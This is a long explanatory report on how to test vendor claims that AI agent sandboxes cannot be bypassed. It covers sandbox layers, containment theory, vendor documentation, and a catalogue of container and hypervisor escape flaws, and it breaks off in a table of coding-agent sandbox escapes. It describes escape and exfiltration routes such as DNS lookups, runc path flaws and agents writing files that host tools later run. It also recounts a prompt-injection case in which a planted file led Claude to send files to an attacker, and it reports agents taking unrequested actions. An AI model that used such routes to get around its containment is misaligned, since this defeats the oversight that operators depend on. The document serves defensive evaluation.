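# How to check a vendor's claim that AI containment cannot be bypassed

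## What containment consists of and what "cannot be bypassed" means

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or calling web services. Containment is the set of technical limits on what an agent can read, change or reach, whatever it tries to do. Companies that run agents usually place them in a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent's code. They build it from containers, virtual machines and filtered networks, which cloud providers already used to keep customers apart. Some vendors say that their containment cannot be bypassed. Security engineers call this property non-bypassability, which means that every relevant action must pass through the mechanism that enforces the rules.

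The case for containing agents rests on how much access they now have. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there. Anthropic divides the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have lowered the chance, but the possible damage grows with every new permission. A sandbox can cap that damage, whatever causes the failure. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's example of credentials, which cannot leak out of a sandbox they never enter, whether the trouble starts with a user, an attacker or a model that finds an odd way to finish its task.

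A sandbox restricts the code inside it without making that code safe. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, a handbook chapter, treats a sandbox as a contract that has to name the assets it protects, the effects the code may have, the point where trust changes, the components that enforce the limits, and the remaining assumptions. The claim that a sandbox "cannot be bypassed" means very little until someone specifies all five.

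### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a coding agent needs a data file from a website. The model only produces text that names a tool and gives its arguments. A separate program, the broker, reads that text, determines whether to act on it and sets up the environment for the download. The broker can reject a malformed request or an unauthorised user, but AI Engineer points out that neither check limits what the download program can do once it starts.

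The container runtime, the software that starts containers, sets those limits. On Linux it restricts which files, processes and network interfaces the program can see, and caps its memory and processor time. If the runtime attaches no network interface, the fetch fails. Most of this work happens before the program runs, so a mistake in the set-up can last as long as the container does. An attacker can also target the software that calls the runtime. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, say they cannot stop an attack that makes this software start a container without gVisor.

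Next, the download program makes a system call, a request to an operating-system kernel, to open a connection. The kernel can reject the call. In an ordinary container, this is the host's kernel. In a microVM, a small virtual machine, a separate guest kernel handles the call and sends packets to a virtual network card, and the software around the virtual machine carries them to the host. The hypervisor, which isolates the guest kernel from the host, does not necessarily check where the packets are going. Firecracker, the microVM software that Amazon Web Services announced in 2018, leaves the filtering of guest traffic to the host.

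On the host, the network policy determines which connections a workload may make. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, *Network Policies* work on IP addresses and ports, and they need a network plugin that can enforce them. Rules at this level can block a server, but they cannot distinguish between two files on the same server or two customers who share an address.

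A gateway can inspect traffic more closely because it handles whole requests, not just packets. A July 2026 post on the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) blog describes a small working example with a proxy that every agent request must pass through, firewall rules that drop all other egress (outgoing traffic), and an allowlist of two websites. The author writes that "there is no second path". Some gateways also decrypt traffic to inspect it. The security firm Pluto Security (2026) found this in Anthropic's hosted agent service as of April 2026.

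If the file is in a company's private storage, the storage service also checks which identity made the request and what the cloud permissions allow that identity to do. Anthropic's deployment documentation describes a pattern in which the agent can call a service without seeing the credential, so code in the sandbox can't copy it. The file is then saved to whatever storage the runtime attached at the start. In Docker, the best-known container software, a shared host directory is writable by default, so the download may change files on the host without any escape from the sandbox.

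Each layer checks only part of this fetch. The kernel checks system calls, the network policy checks addresses, the gateway checks requests, and the storage service checks identities. Proving that traffic cannot bypass the gateway proves nothing about the kernel, and a vendor with an excellent hypervisor may have no egress rules.

### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

Ordinary containers share the host's kernel. The runtime restricts what a program can see and which system calls it can make, but the kernel that handles those calls also enforces the restrictions. *Containers and virtual machines* (2025), a set of MIT course notes, gives the consequence as "Compromise of kernel breaks isolation".

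gVisor puts a second kernel in between. Its central component, the Sentry, reimplements much of Linux as an ordinary program in the language Go. When code in the sandbox asks for its own process number, the Sentry answers from a private table and the host kernel never receives the call. Other requests do lead to calls on the host, but the Sentry makes them itself, from a short list, and passes nothing straight through. An attacker who wants to break out must therefore exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which, gVisor's developers stress, share no code.

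A microVM uses a full guest kernel behind a hypervisor. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, explains the security argument for this architecture: the agent's code cannot reach the host's kernel directly, so an attacker has to get through the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine. E2B and Vercel, two companies that sell hosted sandboxes for agents, rely on this design.

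*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) compared how the three designs used the host. Linux offered about 350 system calls at the time, and the filters differed greatly.

| Design | Kernel that the agent's code calls | System calls to the host that the filter allowed in 2020 | What the host still supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's own | All but 44 | The kernel itself, storage, network, hardware |
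| gVisor | A user-space kernel for each sandbox | 53, or 68 with host networking | The kernel underneath, access to files through a helper process, hardware |
| Firecracker microVM | A complete guest kernel | 36 | The kernel underneath with its built-in hypervisor, disk and network services, hardware |

In the same study, Anjali and colleagues ran processor, memory, network and file workloads on each design and counted which lines of the host's kernel ran at least once. Plain Linux with no sandbox ran 63,163 of 806,318 lines. Firecracker ran 77,392, ordinary containers 90,595 and gVisor 91,161. So both of the stronger designs ran more host kernel code than no sandbox at all. That does not make them weaker, because the count covers code that benign workloads trigger, not code an attacker can control, and a short list of calls gives an attacker much less control. The versions tested are also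 nearly seven years old. But the figures show that workloads still use the host's kernel when a sandbox adds a second one.

A ranking of the three designs is not enough to judge a particular system. Most engineers would rank microVMs above ordinary containers, and *SideKernel* does too, but it says the comparison between other mechanisms depends on the threat model, that is, on who is attacking and what they can already do. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware by itself makes a system more or less secure, because a virtual machine's safety depends on what the host exposes to it. gVisor's developers have a product to defend, but their point is fair. A microVM with many virtual devices and a shared host folder exposes more of the host than one without them.

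### Anderson's reference monitor

The standard account of what an enforcing mechanism must do comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the United States Air Force on computers shared by users with different security clearances. Earlier defences kept outsiders out, but James Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who was already authorised to write and run programs on the machine. An agent in a sandbox is in much the same position, even if no one suspects it of malice.

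The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

- It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter the mechanism has no need to evade it.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can run with the checks suspended, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other requirements too.
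- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Non-bypassability is only the second of these, and Anderson's example shows why it is not enough by itself. On a Honeywell computer of the period, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, though, the program had to call the supervisor, GCOS III, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. If GCOS III itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

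Vendors can still nearly always defend "always invoked" by counting more of the system as part of the mechanism. Every system call from an ordinary container goes to the host's kernel, so its vendor can truthfully say that no such call avoids the enforcing mechanism. But the mechanism is then the Linux kernel, with the 806,318 lines that Anjali and colleagues counted. That is too large to meet Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyze and test.

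A vendor that says "always" also needs to specify what the claim covers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox for the shell commands that the model runs. Anthropic's documentation warns that this sandbox does not cover everything in a session. To put the built-in tools, the connectors to outside services and the automatic scripts behind the same boundary, the user has to run the whole program inside a larger sandbox. A customer could easily read "every command passes through the sandbox" as "every action passes through the sandbox", which is a broader claim.

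Containment can fail through tampering even when the agent cannot bypass it. For example, a gateway on the only route out can fail if the agent can edit the gateway's allowlist. The Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products, treats bypass and tampering as separate questions.

Even a mechanism that meets all three requirements enforces only the list it has. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does not address the author's mistakes. Anderson also excluded from the concept proof of each user's identity, physical security, protected communications and working hardware.

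### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and configuration that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. A component is called "trusted" because the claim depends on it, whether or not anyone has shown it to be trustworthy.

For the file fetch, the trusted computing base includes the processor and its firmware, the host's kernel, any hypervisor, the broker, the container runtime, the network plugin, the gateway, the service that issues identities, and the settings of each. It also includes anything that can change those settings. For instance, a program that can give orders to the container management service can gain access to the host even if the kernel has no flaw. The CNCF example's claim that there is no second path likewise holds only while the firewall rules stay in place and the kernel enforces them. The post's author adds that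 the proxy is one more component to secure and monitor.

Vendors prefer to quote the size of the part they wrote. Firecracker's monitor is about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and it emulates far fewer devices than a general-purpose machine emulator. Those are real gains, but the technical summary *Firecracker* (2020) explains that the code stays this short by using parts of Linux wherever possible for disk access, scheduling, memory management and virtual network interfaces. Those parts also belong to the trusted computing base, so a customer who is quoted 50,000 lines should ask what other code the containment depends on.

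The connecting code deserves at least as much attention as the well-known components. The news outlet Forkast reports that in Anthropic's deployments, the standard isolation software held up and the weaknesses appeared in custom parts. A design can also rely almost entirely on one component by choice. In the hosted service that Pluto Security examined, code in the sandbox runs with administrator rights and without the usual system-call filter, because the designers count gVisor as the boundary. It would be more accurate for an auditor to report that any claim about isolation from the host now depends heavily on gVisor than to mark two controls as missing.

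### Lampson's confinement problem

Anderson's monitor controls access, but not what a program does with information it may legitimately read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) addresses this gap. It describes a customer who gives data to a service program that somebody else wrote. Even if the system blocks all unauthorised access, the program can still pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Such a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike a wrong answer. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it cannot leak.

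Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels use anything the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill. The owner must get a copy, and the service can encode data in the amounts. A strict format for bills limits this leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more drastic measures. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a service might vary its load on the machine, and another program might read the message in the machine's changing speed. Later writers usually count hidden storage channels as covert too.

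Lampson observed that forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be sufficient to confine it. This rule is impractical because the program needs the operating system even to use memory or read a file, and those services can leak as well. In Lampson's workable version, a confined program may call only programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts, and the customer dictates what goes into the bill and the covert channels. Blocking every channel requires listing them all first, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could do so for even a moderately complex system. A customer who can accept some leakage may instead limit how much a channel can carry. Steven Lipner, a member of Anderson's panel, replied in 1975. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he concluded that engineers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little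 penalty, but that closing covert ones would slow the system unreasonably.

Stronger sandboxes can still leak information through shared storage. In *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether one workload can learn about another by timing file reads when the host keeps recently used files in a shared memory cache. The signal persisted across ordinary containers, gVisor and virtual machines wherever the workloads used the same cached files. Dedicated storage, or disk access that avoids the host's cache, weakened or removed it. The storage arrangement mattered more than which sandbox was used. In a demonstration, the timings revealed the broad kinds of action a website's users and administrators were taking, but not the contents of any file. The observer must also run on the same machine, so the result matters much more to a cloud provider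 with many customers per server than to a company that runs its agents on its own hardware.

For most agents, the legitimate channel is the wider one. Even a download request sends out information, because it must at least name the file, and an upload can send far more. A gateway can therefore be impossible to bypass in Anderson's sense and still fail to confine information in Lampson's sense.

### Three questions that one claim can blur

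*Can code inside the sandbox cross the boundary?* The evidence on this technical question is a design, an analysis or a test of one particular configuration. The answer also depends on how the vendor defines an escape. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* policy counts an issue as an escape if it lets arbitrary code run on the host machine. Under a broader definition, an agent escapes when it or its code reaches anything outside the intended boundary, including an internet server that the network rules should have blocked. A vendor using the first definition could truthfully report no escapes even if its customers had several under the second.

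Whether a given model will try to bypass containment has to be judged by observing the model, and its behavior can change with a new version or task even if the sandbox stays the same. Rashidi treats the model's behavior and its containment separately. A well-behaved model can still take a dangerous action if nothing around it prevents that, and an attacker who hijacks a model gains nothing if the execution layer blocks the action. A model can also try without bad intent. One study in Rashidi's survey found that agents took harmless steps nobody had asked for at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. The model's skill also matters somewhat to containment, since a more capable model is more likely to find an existing flaw. But a buyer can learn hardly anything about the strength of the containment from months in which the model made no attempt to bypass it.

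*Can an agent do harm through routes that the rules permit?* Isolation by a hypervisor or kernel does not rule this out, because the agent can do the harm without breaking the isolation. gVisor's developers state that an attacker who takes over a program in the sandbox keeps whatever access the sandbox has by configuration. An agent with permission to delete records can delete the wrong ones. The remedies are fewer permitted destinations, narrower credentials, and checks on which account receives the data as well as which company. *How We Contain Claude*, wal.sh's commentary on Anthropic's May 2026 post, recounts how a malicious file in a workspace led Claude to send files to Anthropic's own service, where they ended up in the attacker's account. The gateway had checked the traffic and let it through because the service was on its allowlist.

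## What vendors promise and what their documents say

Vendors tend to make their strongest claims about containment in blog posts and on product pages. The conditions on those claims usually appear in configuration guides or near the bottom of the same page. The companies compared here all sell or use real enforcement mechanisms, and some are much franker about the limits than their slogans suggest.

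### Claims and stated limits

*Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes how CrowdStrike, a security company, contains the AI agents it uses to find vulnerabilities and attack test systems. One of the seven layers of containment is a tool called ward, which limits the files and network addresses an agent's process can reach. CrowdStrike lists "No escape by construction" among ward's properties, meaning that once ward has applied its limits, neither the agent nor the program running it can widen them. Further down, CrowdStrike writes that "ward is not kernel-exploit-proof" and that it never deploys ward without a container and a virtual machine around it. So an agent with a working kernel exploit could escape ward, and the container and virtual machine would have to stop it.

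CrowdStrike deserves credit for publishing that list of limits. It also admits that a new kind of command could get past its command filter, and that an unanticipated channel would bypass the filters on both commands and tool calls. But its claim that exfiltration is "impossible at the network layer" can only apply to destinations that layer blocks, and it lets agents reach the ones they need, such as the service that runs the model. Some of the seven layers may also be inactive in any given experiment, which matters because the case for the design depends on their combined effect.

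NVIDIA's OpenShell is an open-source runtime for agents. NVIDIA claims in *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) that OpenShell's kernel-level controls "cannot be bypassed through container escape techniques". These controls are Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files a process may use, and seccomp, which filters its system calls. Both attach to the process itself, so they would still apply to an agent that escaped its container, which is an advantage over using a container alone. But the host's kernel enforces both controls, so an escape that takes over the kernel can remove them.

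The default settings weaken the claim further. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, Landlock runs on a "best effort" basis. If the kernel doesn't support it, or a listed path won't open, the sandbox runs without Landlock's restrictions and logs a high-severity finding. A stricter setting prevents the sandbox from starting in those cases, and NVIDIA recommends it wherever a gap would be unacceptable. The March claim also doesn't specify a version. In August 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a critical sandbox escape in OpenShell versions up to 0.0.33, recorded in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026).

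NVIDIA makes a broader promise elsewhere, that the agent "cannot override policies, or leak credentials or private data". But in its own configuration guide, NVIDIA calls each allowed destination "a potential data exfiltration path" and warns that an agent can send files, credentials or conversation history to any host it can reach. This contradicts the promise about leaks, and the guide is better evidence because it describes what particular settings do. The promise does hold for the model provider key, because OpenShell keeps it outside the sandbox.

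Red Hat offers OpenShell as part of its AI platform. The company argues that controls in the application layer can be bypassed by a manipulated agent, and adds: "Controls at the kernel layer cannot." This is true of persuasion, since a kernel enforces its rules whatever the agent has been told, but the kernel may still have flaws. Red Hat also writes that "No single control is sufficient" and labels the release a Developer Preview. In an earlier post, Red Hat claims that "even a compromised agent holds nothing to exfiltrate". The claim concerns credentials, which a proxy adds after a request leaves the sandbox, but the agent still holds the files it is working on.

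Gateway vendors argue instead that rules should be enforced on the network, because an agent can ignore rules in its own software. Aviatrix, which sells cloud firewalls, converts an agent's policy file into firewall rules and says that "no unguarded path to a tool endpoint exists". This covers only agents in an environment that an Aviatrix gateway serves. Aviatrix criticises policy frameworks because nobody can guarantee that every agent loads the policy, but somebody must similarly guarantee that every agent runs behind a gateway. Some rules also depended on a feature that Aviatrix had planned for late summer 2026. Customers get a coverage report that separates the rules in force from those still pending, which is more useful to them than the quoted claim.

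Traefik, another gateway vendor, promises enforcement "that the agent itself cannot disable" in *When Every File is an Attack Vector* (2026). In Anderson's terms, this claim is about tampering. It doesn't cover whether traffic could take another route, and Traefik lists no exclusions.

### How AWS changed its description of Sandbox mode

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents inside Firecracker microVMs. While the service was in preview, AWS wrote in *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* that execution "remains isolated and secure". Customers choose a network mode, and AWS used to promise that Sandbox mode gave "complete isolation with no external network access", as quoted in Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised*.

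On 1 September 2025, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust reported to AWS that the promise did not hold. Sandbox mode blocked ordinary connections but not all communication, because code inside could still look up internet names through the domain name system (DNS). A lookup sends a little information to an outside server and returns some, so an attacker who controlled the code could use lookups to steal data and send commands.

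BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) gives a timeline of AWS's response. AWS reproduced the problem within three days and deployed a fix on 1 November, but had withdrawn it by 17 November. On 23 December it told BeyondTrust that it would change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust disclosed the problem publicly on 16 March 2026. AWS replied that its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode needed DNS to reach Amazon's S3 storage service, but it closed the channel on 15 April.

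An AWS spokesperson said the report "prompted us to update our documentation", according to Hackread's *Researchers Find Data Leak Risk in AWS Bedrock AI Code Interpreter*. AWS's *Resource management* now states that Sandbox mode "Provides limited external network access to AWS services" and names S3 as the example.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that AWS considered the behaviour intended. That may well be true, but the old sentence was still misleading, because a customer who read "no external network access" would not have expected any data to get out. The April fix also suggests that S3 access never needed unrestricted lookups. The new wording made the claim more accurate, but the exposure remained unchanged until that fix.

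Nobody in this dispute broke the virtual machine, and BeyondTrust even praised AWS for the strength of that isolation.

During the dispute, AWS pointed customers who wanted "complete network isolation" to VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to the customer's own private network. But in April 2026, an independent tester writing on haitmg.pl found that VPC mode was still vulnerable unless the customer added a separate DNS firewall, though Sandbox mode was much tighter than before. A sample design in AWS's *Network architecture* includes such a firewall but lists as a "Remaining gap" that filtering domain names does not stop connections made directly to an IP address.

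AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* describes an automated compliance check that tests whether an interpreter uses a private network mode. Interpreters in Sandbox mode and those with full internet access both fail. A customer who needs a private network learns more from that result than from the name of the mode.

### Six parts of a checkable claim

Any of these vendors might claim that "an agent in this product cannot send data to any destination outside the allowlist". Two engineers could test that claim on the same product and disagree in good faith about whether it held. To make it checkable, the vendor has to specify what the claim protects, which boundary it concerns, whom it holds against, in which configuration and for how long it holds, and which channels it excludes.

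OpenShell is a good product to check because NVIDIA documents its defaults in detail. The closest claim in NVIDIA's guide to "containment cannot be bypassed" is that "The sandbox cannot bypass the proxy at the network level." Each sandbox has its own network namespace, a private set of network interfaces, and its only link leads to a proxy. A program that ignores its proxy settings therefore has no other route to the network. The proxy checks the destination's name and port, and the program making the request, against the allowlist, and refuses the connection if nothing matches.

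| Part of the claim | What the slogan leaves open | One possible answer for OpenShell |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Which data? | Everything that code in the sandbox can read, including files, conversation history and any credentials placed there |
| Which boundary | Where does "outside" begin? | At the sandbox's network link to the proxy |
| Against whom | What can the attacker already do? | Control the agent and all its code, but not the host or the operator's account, and without a kernel zero-day (a flaw unknown to the kernel's developers) |
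| Which configuration | Which version and settings? | Version 0.0.85, a named policy file, strict Landlock, automatic approval off |
| How long | When does the claim lapse? | When anyone changes the policy, the software or the host, or destroys the sandbox |
| Excluded channels | Which ways out does it not cover? | Permitted destinations, the model provider, covert channels |

The model provider is on the last row because OpenShell sends requests for the AI model along a separate route, which the proxy handles before it consults the allowlist. NVIDIA advises operators not to add the provider to that list. If the model runs in a provider's cloud, the provider therefore receives whatever the agent puts in its prompts. Taken literally, the running claim is false for such a deployment even with no attacker involved. The vendor can correct the claim by counting the provider as a permitted destination,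 but it has to tell the customer that it is doing so.

Permitted destinations need similar care, because the running claim can be true even when files are not protected. In the incident that wal.sh recounts, files reached an attacker's account on a permitted service, and the claim would still be true.

The configuration row includes Landlock, which controls file access, because files can affect where traffic goes. NVIDIA warns that an agent with write access to system files could replace programs or change how names resolve. When the proxy inspects individual web requests, it defaults to "audit" mode, which logs violations but forwards the traffic anyway. This default doesn't affect the running claim, because the proxy still blocks unlisted destinations. It would, however, make false the narrower claim that an agent may read from a service but not write to it.

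The allowlist can also change while the agent is running. When an agent asks for a new destination, an operator can approve it, and the approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox. Red Hat also describes an automatic mode, in which the agent drafts a rule and a formal checking program can approve it without a human. The program runs four checks on internal cloud addresses and access that uses credentials, and the rule must also raise no security notes. None of the four checks directly tests whether a new destination could receive stolen data. In this mode, "outside the allowlist" may mean outside a list that the agent helped to write, so the answer in the table has this mode turned off.

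After the Bedrock dispute, a careful buyer would also ask about DNS lookups. NVIDIA says the proxy looks up a name only after the policy has allowed the connection. A tester can test this by requesting a forbidden domain and watching for a lookup at that domain's DNS server.

With all six parts fixed, the running claim becomes:

> In OpenShell 0.0.85, with a named policy file, strict Landlock and automatic approval off, code in the sandbox cannot send data it can read to any network destination except those in the policy and the configured model provider. This holds against an attacker who controls the agent and its code but has no kernel zero-day and no control of the host or the operator's account. It no longer holds once anyone changes the policy, the software or the host, or destroys the sandbox. It does not cover misuse of permitted destinations or leaks through covert channels.

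NVIDIA has not published this statement, and nothing above proves it, but a single connection to an unlisted server under the stated conditions would refute it. A buyer could also negotiate parts of the statement. For example, a bank might insist that it cover attackers with a kernel zero-day, and the vendor would need evidence about a much larger trusted computing base.

### What "cannot" commits a vendor to

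Most of the quoted claims are about design. NVIDIA, for instance, argues that because OpenShell enforces its policies outside the agent's process, "the agent cannot override them, even if compromised". To support such a claim, a vendor needs a complete list of the ways out of the sandbox, an argument that each one passes through the enforcing mechanism, code or analysis that others can examine, and evidence that the running system matches the design. One missing route is enough to refute the claim, as name lookups did for AWS's old description of Sandbox mode.

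Red Hat reports that regulated banks and telecommunications operators need to prove to auditors that an agent "could not have" reached a resource, not just that it probably didn't. An activity log cannot prove that access was impossible, because it is only evidence of what the agent did.

A vendor may instead use "cannot" to mean that nobody has managed it so far. CrowdStrike is careful to report only a result: "To date, none of our offensive agents have escaped their intended sandbox boundaries." Its definition of escape includes sending data to an outside host, stealing credentials and running up costs, so a clean record is more impressive than it would be under gVisor's narrower definition. But CrowdStrike does not give the number of runs, the models used, how much effort each agent was allowed or which layers were active, all of which a reader needs to judge the result. The number of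 runs matters even in the simplest case. If each run had an independent 1% chance of an escape, 300 runs would all come out clean about 5% of the time. The risk from real attackers is harder to estimate because they look for a weak spot and then use it repeatedly.

"Cannot" can also be a promise in a contract, where the vendor owes something if the promise is broken. The evidence is the signed text, including what counts as a breach, which configurations qualify, how soon the vendor must report a failure, and how much it will pay. None of the claims quoted here comes from a contract, although laws on misleading claims can apply to marketing too. The configuration clause is likely to cause the most trouble. When Sonrai Security reported a different weakness in the Bedrock sandbox, AWS answered that the behaviour was expected and that customers were responsible for limiting the sandbox's permissions.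 A customer with a contractual promise of isolation could get the same answer, and would then need records of its own settings to dispute it.

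## The record of flaws in containers, virtual machines and agent sandboxes

When someone reports a security flaw in the isolation software behind vendors' claims, the maintainers usually publish an advisory that explains what an attacker could do, which versions have the flaw and where to find a fix. Most of these flaws get a CVE number, which identifies them in an international catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10. This public record contains only flaws that somebody looked for, found and published, so buyers can't use it to calculate the probability that a sandbox will fail. But it shows which assumptions have turned out to be wrong, and a buyer can check whether a new product relies on them.

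### Flaws in the software that starts containers

runc is the program that Docker, Kubernetes and many cloud services use to start containers. It has powerful rights on the host, and it uses them while handling files that may come from an attacker. Those files arrive in a container image, the package from which a container starts.

In February 2019, runc's maintainers disclosed that a malicious container could overwrite runc, the program that starts containers, and take control of the host (CVE-2019-5736). Users had assumed that a container could not alter that program. A fix came with the disclosure, but anyone who ran untrusted images stayed at risk until they installed it. teiss' *can containers improve your cyber security* listed the vulnerability among the flaws that could "erode confidence" in container security.

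A less famous runc flaw from 2019 lasted longer. Linux can attach a security label to a process, which limits what the process may do even if other restrictions fail. An attacker could make runc start a container without that label. The maintainers added a check, but Aleksa Sarai, who helps maintain runc, acknowledges in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025) that this fix was "fairly limited" and that a variant of the attack got past it. Sarai adds that the maintainers had known such a variant was possible and had discussed it at conferences. They were still working on a thorough fix when other people reported the variant.

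A runc flaw disclosed in January 2024 left open a reference to the host's file system that runc should have closed before handing control to the container (CVE-2024-21626). Sophos (2024) warned that a crafted image could use flaws disclosed that month in runc and Docker to run code on the host, and that the danger was greatest where images came from untrusted outsiders. runc's maintainers released a fixed version, but iTnews' *Containers inherit breakout bugs in Linux tools* pointed out that every project built on runc then had to pass the fix on. The Western Australian government's security centre (WA SOC) gave administrators 48 hours to patch. Its *Docker Container Runtime Component Vulnerabilities* (2024) marked the runc flaw as exploited, though the centre had seen no attacks on the state government's own networks.

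Sarai's November 2025 advisory covers three flaws, including the variant of the 2019 flaw. In each, an attacker could reach kernel settings that control the whole host by interfering while runc was preparing a container's files. runc had relied on a file path still leading to the right place when it was used. Two of the flaws affected every known version, and the third affected versions from the 1.0 test releases onward.

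All three attacks require starting a container with custom mount settings, which determine what storage it can access. This limits the exposure considerably. An agent that only runs inside a container someone else configured would not meet the condition, but one that writes container build files and gets them run might, because build files can contain such settings.

These three flaws also show why counting layers of defence is risky. Security labels would have blocked some attacks that used the first two flaws, but the third flaw let an attacker switch the labels off. A customer could have listed the container and the labels as two independent barriers, although one program set up both. Mapping the container's administrator to an ordinary user on the host gave better protection against the first two flaws, because that user has no right to change those kernel settings.

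*CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026), disclosed in June 2026, is another runc flaw in the handling of file paths, with a severity of only 3.3. A malicious image could make runc create a few fixed links on the host, or delete files with one particular name. The same version of runc was safe under Docker, which adds a protective layer to each image, but vulnerable under two other popular tools, Podman and containerd. So a buyer can't tell from the runc version alone whether a vendor was at risk.

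containerd, which manages images and calls runc, had more serious problems of its own that month. AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* (2026) lists five flaws that AWS had identified in versions 1.7 to 2.3. The worst could let an attacker run code in other workloads on the same machine. Another let a crafted image run commands on the host, because containerd passed on the image's descriptive labels without checking them. The false assumption was that a description is harmless.

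Google Cloud describes the flaws as critical for containerd but rates them only "High" for its own Kubernetes service, because an attacker must already have permission to create pods, which are groups of containers. That reasoning is sound for a company where only its engineers create pods, but less reassuring for an agent platform that starts containers from images its users supply.

### Two incomplete years for NVIDIA's toolkit

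The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors, so it is common on machines that run AI. In September 2024 NVIDIA released a fix for a flaw that could let a container reach the host's files (CVE-2024-0132). Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reported that the fix did not fully work. In February 2025 *CVE-2025-23359* (Yupeng, 2025) announced a way around the fix that affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.17.3. NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.17.4.

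For about five months, a customer could install the official fix, mark the flaw as resolved and still be vulnerable. The toolkit had relied on the location of files that the container supplied, and the first fix blocked only some of the ways an attacker could exploit this.

NVIDIA disclosed another flaw in July 2025, in the steps that prepare a container to start. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity 9.0 and classes it as an untrusted search path. This means that a program looks for its components in places an attacker can influence, and here an attacker could run code with elevated rights. Both NVIDIA flaws, like those in runc, arose where a privileged program outside the container used something from inside it.

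### Kernels and hypervisors

A flaw in the host's kernel can defeat an ordinary container even if the container runtime has no flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reported in August on an 18-year-old memory error in Linux's code for SCTP, a network protocol. Researchers at Tencent said they had used it to escape a container and reach the host. Maher (2026) writes in *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* that OVSwrap, another kernel flaw made public that summer, may be reachable from a container with certain permissions.

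Not every kernel flaw lets an attacker escape a container. In 2022 researchers disclosed one that allowed escapes in some circumstances (CVE-2022-0492), but Aqua Security's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability* found that the hardening in common container configurations blocked it. A vendor that had removed that hardening for convenience would have been vulnerable.

Hypervisors have flaws too. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, disclosed a flaw in its ESXi hypervisor that let an attacker with administrator rights inside a virtual machine run code on the host (CVE-2025-22224). Broadcom released patches with the advisory, but it had information that attackers were already using the flaw. Customers had assumed that full control of a virtual machine gave no control of the host. The flaw is relevant to agents because some hosted services give them administrator rights inside the sandbox.

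In 2026, Google Cloud told customers of its VMware service about more flaws in ESXi and its management software. It rated them critical and knew of no workaround, so customers had to wait for Google to apply Broadcom's patches. The flaws show that a hypervisor needs the same continuous patching as a container runtime, although a critical rating alone does not mean that a guest can escape.

*The Wall That Holds* (Callahan, 2026), a machine-written article about Anthropic's containment, describes a flaw called SharedRoot that allowed escape from the virtual machine around local sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Anthropic reportedly responded by controlling more strictly what passes between the virtual machine and the host. The article does not attribute the flaw to the standard hypervisor, though it is weak evidence for the details.

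### What Pillar Security found in coding agents

Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI agents, spent several months studying four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways out of the sandbox. In almost every case, the agent wrote something it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran it, loaded it or treated it as safe, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox itself.

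These sandboxes generally let an agent change files in the project folder and protect everything else. But the developer's other tools also read that folder, and some of its files specify which programs those tools run, outside the sandbox and with the developer's permissions. An agent can therefore obey every sandbox rule and still determine what runs on the host. Limiting its writes to the project does not prevent it from affecting the host.

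Cohen and colleagues sort the seven routes by four mistaken assumptions:

| Assumption that failed | Routes | Products | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
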